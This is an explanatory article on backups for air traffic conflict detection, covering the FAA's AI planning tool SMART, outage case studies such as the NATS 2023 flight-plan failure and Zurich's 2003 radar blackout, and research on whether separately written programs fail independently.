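# Redundancy, backup algorithms and manual fallback for AI conflict detection

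## What conflict detection is and where AI enters it

Conflict detection means predicting, early enough for someone to act, that two aircraft, vehicles or vessels will come too close to each other. Air traffic controllers have used conflict detection software for decades, and ships and cars also carry detectors. Any detector can fail, so a safety-critical service keeps a backup, which may be a duplicate system, a different algorithm, a second source of data, or a person ready to take over. Machine learning makes it harder to choose a backup, because engineers often cannot predict which inputs a learned detector will get wrong. The problem is best documented in air traffic, because operators there layer their defences and investigate failures.

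### The terms, and one prediction worked through

The separation minimum is the smallest distance that the rules permit between two aircraft. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) gives it as 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically for en-route airspace, where aircraft cruise between their departure and arrival areas. Two aircraft lose separation only when both distances are too small at the same time, so one may pass directly above another with 1,000 feet between them.

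A conflict is a predicted breach of that minimum. EUROCONTROL (2017), the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, uses the word this way in its guidelines on short-term conflict alert, the warning system that most of its members' controllers have on their screens. Because a conflict is a prediction, a detector can be wrong. It can fail to warn of a real conflict (a missed alert) or give a warning that nobody needed (a nuisance alert). EUROCONTROL divides unneeded warnings into alerts that follow the system's rules correctly but make no operational sense, and "false" alerts that come from bad data such as a radar reflection. Both kinds distract the controller, and the broad sense of "nuisance alert" includes both.

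Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same level. Seen from one of them, the other is 20 nautical miles ahead and 4 miles to the side. It closes at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute, along the line ahead, while the sideways gap stays constant. After 2.5 minutes it passes 4 miles to the side. The pair is in conflict because that distance is less than the 5-mile separation minimum.

Zou and colleagues give the formulas that cover any geometry. Let Δp be the intruder's position relative to one's own aircraft and Δv its relative velocity. The time to the closest point of approach is

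t = −(Δv · Δp) / |Δv|²

and the distance at that time is

d = |Δv × Δp| / |Δv|

Here Δp is (20, 4) and Δv is (−480, 0). The dot product is −9,600, and dividing 9,600 by 480², or 230,400, gives a t of 0.0417 hours, or 2.5 minutes. The cross product has a magnitude of 1,920, and dividing it by 480 gives 4 miles. If t is negative, the aircraft are already moving apart and will get no closer than they are now.

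The breach begins before the closest point. If the intruder passes 4 miles to the side, the distance falls to 5 miles when the intruder is still 3 miles ahead, about 2 minutes and 8 seconds after the start. It then stays below 5 miles for 45 seconds.

All of this assumes that both aircraft fly straight. For aircraft with planned turns, Zou and colleagues split each route into straight legs and compare the legs that overlap in time. If the intruder will turn after 1.5 minutes, the first leg ends with the aircraft 8.9 miles apart, and the calculation restarts from there. The method still assumes constant speed and leaves out the curve of the turn and errors in the forecast track. In practice, controllers allow for such errors by adding a buffer to the 5 miles.

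The size of the buffer depends on how far ahead the system predicts. If the direction of relative motion is off by three degrees, the passing distance in the example becomes either about 3 miles or just over 5, and at just over 5 there was never a conflict. At 160 miles, or 20 minutes away at the same closing speed, the same error moves the passing point by more than 8 miles. At that range, a designer can catch every conflict only by warning about many pairs that would have passed safely, and can keep such nuisance alerts few only by missing some conflicts. Better prediction reduces this tradeoff but does not eliminate it.

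### Layers of warning

Air traffic services do not rely on a single detector. They look for trouble at several ranges, and different people act at each.

| Layer | Warning time | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Flow planning | Hours, sometimes days | Traffic managers, who change routes and departure times |
| Medium-term conflict detection | About 20 minutes | Controllers, who adjust a route, level or heading |
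| Short-term conflict alert (STCA) | Up to about 2 minutes | Controllers, who instruct the crews at once |
| Airborne collision avoidance (TCAS, ACAS X) | Under a minute | Pilots, who follow the system's command to climb or descend |
| Visual lookout | Seconds | Pilots |

Flow planning manages the number of aircraft in each sector, the block of airspace that one controller team handles. If a traffic manager sees that a sector will have too many aircraft at four o'clock, they can hold some of them on the ground. Medium-term detection checks pairs of aircraft for conflicts, using their intended routes because a straight-line forecast is of little use over 20 minutes.

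STCA exists because controllers overlook things. EUROCONTROL attributes this to selective attention, in which people look for information that fits the picture they already have and can miss a conflict outside it. STCA adds its own alerting logic, which works mainly from surveillance tracks. In the example above, a system that warned two minutes before the breach would raise its alert about 8 seconds after the start. In those two minutes, the controller must notice the alert, work out a solution, give the instruction and hear the crew read it back, and then the crew must change the aircraft's path.

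The system also has known gaps. It can warn only about aircraft whose transponders report their altitude, and operators can switch off its alerts for particular flights or areas, such as military aircraft in formation. EUROCONTROL advises against expecting STCA to give adequate warning of every relevant situation, because its settings must strike a balance between giving warnings and avoiding nuisance alerts. According to SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic research, this balance is hardest to find near airports, where the separation minima are smaller and aircraft turn, climb and descend more often.

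TCAS, the collision avoidance system that airliners now carry, and its intended successor, ACAS X, run on board the aircraft. They interrogate the transponders of nearby aircraft and give instructions directly to the pilots. Once a pilot reports a manoeuvre that such a system has commanded, the controller must not try to alter the aircraft's path. The last safeguard is the pilot's visual lookout, which offers little protection at a closing speed of 8 miles a minute.

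EUROCONTROL divides these tools into safety nets and decision-support tools, a distinction that matters for backups. STCA is a safety net. Its only purpose is to add safety, and planners are to ignore it when they calculate how many aircraft a sector can take. Tools that look further ahead, such as medium-term detection, support decisions, and air traffic services often introduce them so that controllers can handle more traffic. Controllers who lose a decision-support tool may therefore have more aircraft than they can manage unaided, whereas those who lose a safety net still have a workload that planners set without counting on it.

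### Where AI stands in late 2026

The most prominent use of AI in air traffic is in the outermost layer. On 21 September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already sold route-planning software to airlines, built it under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the first sites were the three large airports around Washington: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing, to forecast demand hours, days or weeks ahead. FedScoop reported that the aim is to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

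The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a tool that will "identify potential conflicts before they occur". In this context, "conflicts" are clashes of schedule and capacity, not predicted breaches of a separation minimum. The fact sheet gives examples in which airlines and the FAA plan from different data and discover problems only when flights are at the gate or already in the air. It calls SMART a "planning layer" and leaves separation to controllers.

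The software's output passes through several people before it can affect an aircraft. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington study the output and send recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Phillip Buckendorf, the developer's chief executive, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the machine never makes a decision.

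Critics have mostly questioned the process. In the same KUNR report, Don Beyer, who represents the district around Reagan National in Congress, objected to the use of his constituents as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system. The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said in a statement in TPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART, so it could not comment on the tool's effect on the workforce. Dave Riley, a former controller, told the same reporters that he did not fear the tool, because people still separate the aircraft, but doubted that it would do much about the shortage of controllers. On 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend the rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight.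 House Democrats also asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART. According to iAfrica's *FAA’s New AI Air Traffic Tool Faces Scrutiny After US Ground Stop*, one of their worries is that the AI might "hallucinate" safety-critical information.

The FAA went ahead and extended SMART to all 22 of its en-route control centres on 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. It reported that 180 flights had been rerouted, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. That is fewer than four flights a day, and the figures measure efficiency, so they are little evidence of how the tool behaves when its forecasts are wrong.

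Three days later a communications failure stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the FAA had ruled out SMART as the cause, and officials pointed to ageing equipment. Unnamed sources in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) blamed a network update that led to a reboot and a crash. A telecom outage had already overshadowed the launch day in September. No one produced evidence against the AI tool in either case, but both show how much the rest of the system depends on ordinary lines and switches.

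The latest account comes from MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, which covered a House hearing on 1 December. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, said the agency was still validating SMART with airlines and ran it separately from the systems in towers and en-route centres. To illustrate its value, he cited a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights to divert. He argued that better forecasts could have helped planners route flights around it. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, questioned the assurance that SMART leaves controllers' procedures unchanged. He said the aviation unions should be confirming this if it were true, but they were telling him the opposite. Bedford did not name any benchmarks when asked which ones would show that the tool was ready to expand.

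The evidence so far suggests that a failure of SMART would waste time and fuel before it led to a loss of separation. A bad forecast could still cause harm indirectly by sending too many aircraft into one sector and adding to the load on the layers below. The human reviews provide some protection against that, provided the reviewers can tell a bad recommendation from a good one.

Closer to the aircraft, AI is still mainly at the research stage. Zou and colleagues think machine-learning methods are a long way from working in operational control, and name trustworthiness and certification as the obstacles. Controllers' new tools tend to be conventional. For example, since 2024 the Maastricht centre, which handles upper airspace over part of north-western Europe, has helped controllers resolve conflicts with a display called LORD, which uses explicit geometry that a controller can inspect. The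 European project AWARE is an example of research on AI assistants for controllers. Such an assistant would work beside the person who separates the aircraft, so its errors would affect separation far more directly than SMART's. In the airborne layer, researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the decision tables of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft.

### What can stand behind a detector

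People often confuse six terms that describe arrangements for failure. Redundancy is having more than one way to perform a function, such as two computers that both run the detector. Diversity is redundancy whose members differ in design, data or principle, as when one detector measures the distance between aircraft and another checks whether they will occupy the same square of a grid at the same time. Failover is the automatic transfer of a function from a failed member to its backup. Fallback is the reduced mode a system enters after a failure, perhaps with wider spacing and fewer aircraft. Manual reversion happens when people take over a function because the automation is unavailable or they no longer trust it. Manual override happens when a person rejects or replaces the output of automation that is still running, as when a facility manager turns down a SMART recommendation.

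### Why nobody notices

Failover and manual reversion can begin only after a person or device detects that the conflict detector has failed. With much other equipment, failure is easy to notice. When a radio fails, the controller finds out at the next call that gets no answer. A conflict detector gives no such cue, because the screen shows no alert both when there is no conflict and when the detector has missed one.

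A hypothetical example shows that silence is weak evidence of a failed detector. Suppose that a real conflict arises in one of every 1,000 two-minute periods, and that a working detector catches 99% of conflicts and never raises a nuisance alert. In any one period, a working detector has a 99.9% chance of staying silent, and a failed one has a 100% chance. Over 1,000 periods, or about 33 hours, the working detector still has a 37% chance of staying silent throughout. That much silence therefore raises the odds that the detector has failed by a factor of less than three. Nuisance alerts have a side benefit, because each one shows that at least part of the system is working, and controllers get this sign less often when the detector is better tuned.

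A detector failure is easier to notice when the program stops completely. EUROCONTROL requires that controllers and supervisors see a status message when STCA is unavailable, and a simple check on whether the program is running can trigger it. That check does not detect wrong answers from a program that is still running. A learned detector may handle most encounters well but miss one particular geometry, and its regular alerts on the others will keep controllers trusting it.

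EUROCONTROL recommends that air traffic services keep a record of every alert and study whether it was justified, but these records do not include alerts that the system failed to give. To find those, analysts have to search the recorded tracks for aircraft that came too close without a warning. Controllers may also overlook these omissions, because of the same habits of attention that make a detector necessary.

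The next layer often reveals a missed conflict. If STCA warns of a pair of aircraft that the medium-term tool didn't flag, that tool may have failed, but the controller finds out with two minutes left instead of twenty. It's also possible that both detectors worked correctly, because an aircraft that turns or climbs unexpectedly produces the same sequence.

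## Duplicate systems and why they fail together

The simplest backup for a detector is a second copy of it. Engineers need to write and check only one program, and controllers who lose the first copy get the same functions from the second.

A hot standby runs all the time and receives the same data as the active machine. It already holds the current tracks when the active machine stops, so it can take over within seconds. A cold standby sits idle until someone starts it and loads the current picture, which may take minutes. That is too slow for STCA, which gives two minutes of warning, but acceptable for medium-term detection. The advantage of a cold standby is that it does not receive the message that crashed the active machine, unless something resends it.

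In two-out-of-three voting, three machines run at the same time, and a voter passes on any answer that at least two of them give. Two working machines can make up for a failed one without anyone having to notice the failure first. Suppose a memory fault makes one copy of STCA drop an aircraft from its list. A hot standby might not take over, because the active program is still running. With voting, the other two copies still raise an alert if that aircraft comes into conflict with another, and they outvote the faulty copy. With only two machines, the system can detect a disagreement but can't tell which machine is wrong. All three machines depend on a single voter, so engineers keep it as simple as they can.

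A voting arrangement is slightly less available than a standby pair. If each machine is down one time in 10,000 and failures are independent, both machines of a standby pair are down together once in 100 million. Voting needs two working machines out of three, so it fails when any of the three possible pairs is down, which happens three times in 100 million.

Both arrangements work well against faults that affect one machine, such as a failed disk or power supply. They don't protect against software faults, which every copy contains, or bad inputs that every copy receives. If three identical copies of a neural network miss the same crossing geometry, the voter gets three matching answers and no alert appears.

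### Putting a number on shared failures

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly separate members. The beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate how much such failures matter. Let q be the fraction of time that each machine is unavailable, and let β be the share of that unavailability whose cause also disables the other machine. The chance that both are down is then approximately

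βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers failures from shared causes, and the second covers coincidental failures. With q at one in 10,000 and β at 5%, the first term is 5 in a million and the second is about 9 in a billion. The total is about 5 in a million, 500 times the one in 100 million for independent machines.

Nearly all of that total comes from the first term, so more copies hardly help. Adding a third machine that shares the same 5% leaves the total at about 5 in a million, whereas three independent machines would all be down only one time in a trillion. Making each machine ten times more reliable improves the pair only tenfold, whereas an independent pair would improve a hundredfold. Halving β would halve the total.

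The model's weak point is β, which engineers often have to estimate from little data. They can lower β for fires and power cuts by putting the machines in separate rooms with separate power supplies. But when a particular input triggers a software fault, two identical copies receiving that input will almost always fail together, so β is close to 1 and the second copy adds almost no protection.

### The UK flight-plan failure of August 2023

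NATS, the main provider of air traffic services in the UK, lost both systems in an identical pair in this way on 28 August 2023. The systems processed flight plans, working out which part of each route lay in UK airspace and supplying the details to controllers. They did not detect conflicts themselves, but medium-term conflict detection relies on this kind of information.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The airline's plan complied with the international rules. EUROCONTROL's central system converted it to the European format and, as usual, added extra waypoints, the named positions that define a route.

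At 08:32 the plan reached NATS. The software found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates because EUROCONTROL had added them and they weren't in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in northern France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software accepted the match, which placed the flight's exit from UK airspace long before its entry. It treated this as a critical error, disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode, as its designers intended, to keep corrupt data away from controllers.

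The secondary system took over at once, received the same plan, ran the same search and stopped for the same reason. Both systems were down within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival. They had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but used the same software and the same type of hardware.

Restarting the system didn't help because the message switch that fed it removed a plan from the queue only after the system had finished processing it. The Los Angeles plan stayed at the front, and the switch sent it again at every reconnection. An on-call engineer took an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart, which also failed. NATS did not bring in the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer estimated that it then took less than 30 minutes to find the solution, which was to move the plan out of the queue.

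Meanwhile staff entered flight plans by hand, but they could manage only about 60 an hour, compared with 700 to 800 on a normal busy day. NATS had four hours of processed flight data stored, but that data grew less accurate as aircraft changed speed, route or level, and staff had to spend most of their effort updating flights already in the air. NATS therefore cut traffic across UK airspace to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, and to only 30 by 13:00. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. There were no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from it.

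The manual fallback kept flights safe, but only because NATS drastically cut their number. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to process 80% of the normal volume by hand through the busiest seven months. It also expected that this much manual entry would raise the error rate to an unsafe level. The panel agreed that the expansion was not justified.

NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer failed to include the necessary logic in the code. The 2018 version had a separate check that would have flagged the route as nonsensical, passed that plan to staff and let the system process the rest. The manufacturer left this check out when it rewrote much of the software in 2021. NATS discovered the omission only in June 2024, through further testing. The system had processed more than 15 million plans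 without this combination of circumstances arising.

NATS defended the decision to let the software stop, arguing that the program could not distinguish one bad plan from many and that stopping raised an immediate alarm. The manufacturer added that messages must stay in order, because later updates to a flight may be corrupted if the first message is missing. Both companies said the secondary was mainly meant to cover hardware failures and broken connections. The panel still concluded that the design should have isolated the offending data. Its case is convincing, because setting aside the plan that the primary was processing when it stopped would have required manual work on only one flight. The manufacturer conceded that, with hindsight, the design should not have allowed the secondary to receive data that had already stopped the primary.

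The panel made 34 recommendations, several of them about backups. It asked NATS to review its software assurance and contingency arrangements, to match the engineers on site to traffic levels, and to explain, with evidence, which systems use diverse software. NATS already used diverse software for its most safety-critical systems, including radio and radar, but cited the cost of developing, integrating and checking it elsewhere. The panel told the regulator to give more weight to lost capacity when choosing which systems to audit. The regulator had not audited the changes to this system, partly because it judged that a failure would have little effect on safety.

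### Zurich's blank screens

Zurich's radar system had more varied backups than the British flight-plan system, but it still failed completely on 11 November 2003. The Federal Aircraft Accident Board's *Final Report on Total Failure of Radar Air Picture Presentation* (2008) describes three computers that combined data from several radars into tracks. One was active, one was a hot standby and one was a cold standby. If all three failed, controllers could switch to a different tracking program on different hardware. If that failed too, they could display data from a single radar.

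All of these routes led to the same display system, and one central computer controlled the machines that drew the picture. A specialist investigating a brief loss of tracks eleven days earlier found that three standby display machines had an abnormally high processor load. The specialist restarted one in the morning without trouble. In the evening, the specialist restarted a second and began to shut down the third before the second was ready for service. The central computer lost control of the network and sent shutdown commands to all the other display machines. Within about a minute, all 29 radar screens in the control room were black. The central computer had a hot standby, but it offered no protection against an active machine that was still running and sending harmful commands.

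The technicians had not warned the controllers about the work. The controllers stopped departures and asked neighbouring centres to send no more aircraft. They transferred arriving flights to the tower, where the radar screens still worked. Radio and telephone lines were unaffected, traffic was fairly light, and the crews whom investigators questioned reported no TCAS alerts. The first screens came back after a few minutes and the last after about 15.

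Nobody established why the central computer behaved as it did. That night the specialist and a colleague repeated the steps ten times without a problem. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, later ran automated restarts on a test system for three months. It saw a comparable fault only after 120,000 restarts, which it equated to about 500 years of operation. The investigators noted that Skyguide had not specified which software version it tested. The 500-year figure may also overstate how rare the fault was in service, since the real failure came when someone restarted overloaded machines in quick succession, and ordinary test restarts may not reproduce those conditions.

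In December 2003 skyguide changed the software so that it could not automatically shut down more than three machines at once. In April 2004 skyguide added a second, independent display system with an auxiliary screen at every workstation. An independent screen would have given the controllers a picture of the traffic that evening, which another tracking computer would not have done.

### Backups that have already failed

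The Zurich specialist had restarted the standby machines because they might not have worked if controllers had needed them. Engineers call this kind of fault a dormant failure. The backup has failed, but nobody finds out until the next test or until the active system stops.

Frequent testing reduces the time that a failed backup goes unnoticed. Suppose a backup fails on average once in 10,000 hours and staff test it every 720 hours, or about once a month. The chance that it fails between two tests is about 720 in 10,000, or 7.2%. The failure is about equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so a failed backup stays dead for half the interval on average. The backup is therefore dead for about 3.6% of the time. Daily tests would reduce this to about 0.12%. These figures leave out repair time.

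With monthly tests, the backup would be dead in about one failover in 28. If the primary is unavailable one time in 10,000, both are down about 3.6 times in a million. This is close to the figure for shared causes from the beta-factor model, although here the two machines fail independently.

The calculation assumes that each test finds every fault. A test that checks only whether the program is running would pass a standby that is too slow to do its job. A full switchover with live traffic reveals more, and regular switchovers were part of the Zurich system manager's duties. But work on a standby can also disturb the active system, as the Zurich restarts did. The Swiss investigators asked the aviation regulator to consider limiting some technical work to the hours between midnight and 5 a.m.

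Sometimes staff know that a backup is weak and have to carry on. In 1996 the US National Transportation Safety Board warned that some ageing computers at en-route centres were increasingly likely to run with compromised redundancy. A shortage of qualified technicians and working spare parts was slowing repairs. Two years later the main computer at a New England centre locked up while 75 controllers were directing 340 aircraft. According to Route Fifty's *New England air traffic control systems crash* (1998), the centre switched within seconds to its backup, the Direct Access Radar Channel (DARC), which then also had glitches.

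### Whether the backup still warns of conflicts

DARC had a more basic limitation, because on its own it could not detect conflicts. American en-route centres ran on a computer called Host, with a second Host processor as a spare and DARC behind both. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Using the Direct Access Radar Channel During the HOST Replacement Program* (1998), DARC showed each aircraft's position, identity, altitude and speed, but it did not project routes or warn controllers when two aircraft were too close or when one was too low. The auditors found that DARC was more than 99% reliable, but this figure applies only to the limited functions it had.

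Controllers on DARC also had to write flight details by hand and telephone neighbouring centres, so they spaced aircraft further apart. Their union estimated that this could cut peak capacity by at least half. On 6 November 1997, software problems with the Host processors left the Indianapolis centre on DARC for 14 and a half hours and delayed 304 flights. The spare Host processor did not prevent the outage, but DARC, a separate system, kept running.

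If only the display computer failed, Host went on tracking aircraft and the conflict alerts still worked. If Host failed, or if an engineer disconnected it from DARC, the alerts disappeared. Controllers did not always know which mode they were in. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) describes an outage at the Boston centre on 6 December 1998, when an engineer deliberately disconnected the two systems and controllers saw the message "DARC DISABLED", although DARC was running. About 20 minutes into the outage, two airliners passed 400 feet and 1.07 miles apart. The board did not think the confusion had directly contributed to that incident, but it asked for a clearer message and better training. The Salt Lake City centre had asked for a change to the message in 1995.

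Staff also had little practice with the backup. The supervisor on duty in Boston had last controlled aircraft with DARC about eight years earlier. At the five centres that the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General visited, fully qualified controllers' main chance to use DARC with real traffic was during planned Host shutdowns on the midnight shift, but 41% of them had not worked that shift in the previous year.

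In April 2000, while Host was down for maintenance at the Denver centre, a controller was handling about 17 aircraft on DARC, which had no conflict detector. She did not notice that two airliners at the same level were converging until one of the pilots reported that he was climbing in response to TCAS. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a supervisor estimated that Host would have raised an alert when the aircraft were about 20 miles apart.

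The board wrote that letter after two airliners collided near Lake Constance in July 2002, while Zurich's main radar processing was down for maintenance. Its description of Zurich's backup was preliminary because the German investigation was still under way. The board also cited an FAA simulation of the encounter using American equipment. In the simulation, the main system gave a warning early enough to prevent the loss of separation, but that warning would not be available when the main system was down. The board found no apparent technical obstacle to conflict alerts in backup systems and asked the FAA to add them wherever practicable.

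The FAA first replaced DARC's hardware and software. Route Fifty's *FAA testing new backup system* (2004) reported that Denver would receive the new system, Enhanced Backup Surveillance, in March 2005, ahead of 19 other centres. The FAA Academy's *DARC (EBUS)* (2005), a course for en-route controllers, still taught the difference between working with Host and without it.

En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM) was a larger change, replacing both Host and its backup. Before it entered service, the FAA's *En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM)* promised a "fully functional backup system" with conflict alerts and altitude warnings, so that a primary failure would no longer force the agency to restrict traffic. The system did not always meet this design aim. In April 2014 ERAM failed at the Los Angeles centre, and flights across the western United States stayed on the ground for up to two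 and a half hours.

A backup that does everything the primary does is likely to share much of the primary's software, so one bad flight plan may stop both, as it did in Britain. A simpler, separate backup such as DARC can survive the primary's software faults, but controllers may lose conflict alerts just when a failure has added to their work. The FAA may face this choice again, because its *Brand New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS) Fact Sheet* promises a new national system, including new software, by the end of 2028.

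## Whether different algorithms fail independently

Two copies of one program fail on the same input, so engineers who want a better backup may write a second program. A separate team might not repeat the first team's mistakes. When engineers run several separately written versions and compare the answers, they call it N-version programming. The optimistic case for it has three steps:

1. Two teams build two detectors without consulting each other.
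2. The detectors' errors are therefore independent, so a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely.
3. The chance that both miss a conflict is therefore the product of their separate miss rates.

If two detectors fail independently and each misses one conflict in 1,000, the pair should miss only one in a million. This would reduce the testing needed, because confirming a rate of one in a million directly takes about 1,000 times as many test conflicts as confirming one in 1,000.

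Multiplying the two detectors' miss rates gives the combined miss rate if their errors are independent and either detector can raise the alert alone. The calculation doesn't cover nuisance alerts, which could nearly double because controllers would receive them from both detectors. Separate teams may not produce independent errors, since teams that never speak to each other can still find the same encounters difficult.

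### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to read up to 100 points representing radar echoes, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. One condition was whether a set of points fitted inside a circle of a given radius. Conflict detection also applies geometry to radar positions, so the experiment is relevant here despite its military subject.

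Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers used a different 200 for each program, so that a single test set would not filter out the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

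The programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed in 9,656 of the million cases, just under 1%. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255, about ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

To check whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers calculated

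z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

K is the number of coincident failures (1,255), n is the number of cases (one million), and P is the probability, under independence, that at least two programs fail on a given case. The numerator is the excess of coincident failures over the expected number, and the denominator is the typical size of a random fluctuation, about 11 cases. The result was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

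The faults show how programmers who never spoke to each other made the same mistakes. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if the other two are on the same side of it and 180 degrees if they are on opposite sides. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. The participant with the most experience of real-time programming shared several faults with other participants.

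Diversity still helped. In later figures from the same researchers, groups of three programs with a majority vote failed about 40 times in a million on average, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed only about once in a million. Reliability also varied widely around these averages. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some of the three-program groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

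### The dispute that followed

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected the experiment, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote the critics' objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics called the work a "casual programming process" by classroom programmers and said there was too little testing and the problem was too small. They pointed to their own experiment with six programs in six languages, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

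Knight and Leveson replied that this count did not show whether programs fail together, because a voter compares outputs and two different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. The UCLA team had published no test of whether its programs' failures coincided more often than chance would predict. Its specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. The average failure rate in Knight and Leveson's 27 programs was 0.07%, far below the 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though the test cases there may have been deliberately difficult.

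The best evidence on their side came from NASA. Researchers at four universities produced 20 programs with a method close to the one the critics recommended, and the analysis again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, was in the group that reached this conclusion.

The reply is convincing on independence, but it leaves open whether professional programmers would do better, because all of these university experiments used students. Michael Lyu, another of the critics, later co-wrote *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* with Cai and Vouk, which still calls the correlation of faults a debatable topic. Knight and Leveson claimed that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, and that designers of life-critical systems should not rely on such a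 calculation. They never claimed that N-version programming doesn't work.

### Why separate teams miss the same encounters

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained that programs written in complete isolation from each other can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others for every programmer.

Competent teams could write many different detectors from one specification. Let θ(x) be the fraction of all these possible detectors that would miss encounter x. Two detectors picked at random each have a probability θ(x) of missing x. Because the two teams did not coordinate, their errors on any given encounter are independent, so the probability that both miss it is θ(x)².

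In service, however, nobody knows in advance which encounter will come next. The chance that both detectors miss a random encounter is the average of θ² over all encounters. By the definition of variance, this equals

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average miss rate of one detector, so the first term is the rate at which two detectors would fail together if their failures were independent. The second term is the variance in difficulty between encounters, which is positive unless every encounter is equally difficult. So in any realistic traffic, two separately built detectors will on average fail together more often than the product of their miss rates.

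For example, suppose that 1% of encounters are hard, and that each detector misses 10% of the hard ones and none of the others. Each misses one encounter in 1,000 overall. Both miss 1% of the hard ones (10% of 10%), or one encounter in 10,000 overall. Assuming independence would give one in a million, which is too low by a factor of 100. In the formula, the first term is 0.000001 and the variance is 0.000099.

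With these figures, an encounter that one detector misses must be a hard one, so the other detector has a 10% chance of missing it too, compared with its usual 0.1%. The second detector still catches nine out of ten of the conflicts that the first one misses. That is a large benefit, but much smaller than the 999 out of 1,000 it would catch if the two detectors failed independently.

Eckhardt and Lee also asked how many versions a designer would need. In one illustration, a single version fails twice in 10,000 cases on average, and the target for a majority vote is less than one failure in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but 17 are needed if some inputs are harder than others to a plausible degree. Adding versions also makes the vote more likely to be wrong on any input that more than half of all teams would get wrong.

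The formula gives the average over all possible pairs. A particular pair can do better or worse, and measuring θ(x) would require commissioning a great many detectors. The result therefore gives engineers a reason not to multiply failure rates, but no figure to use instead. The beta-factor model does supply a figure, but it needs an estimate of the shared causes and does not explain where they come from.

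### Choosing methods that differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams work in the same general way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that managers deliberately assign to different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θA for method A and θB for method B. The chance that both detectors miss a random encounter becomes

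E[θA] · E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the encounters that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens if A does well where B does badly. The two then fail together less often than independent detectors would.

The table extends the earlier example. Each detector now has its own hard 1% of encounters and misses 10% of those, so each still misses one encounter in 1,000.

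| Share of A's hard encounters that are also hard for B | Chance that both miss an encounter |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 |
| One in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One in 100 | 1 in a million, as under independence |
| None | Never |

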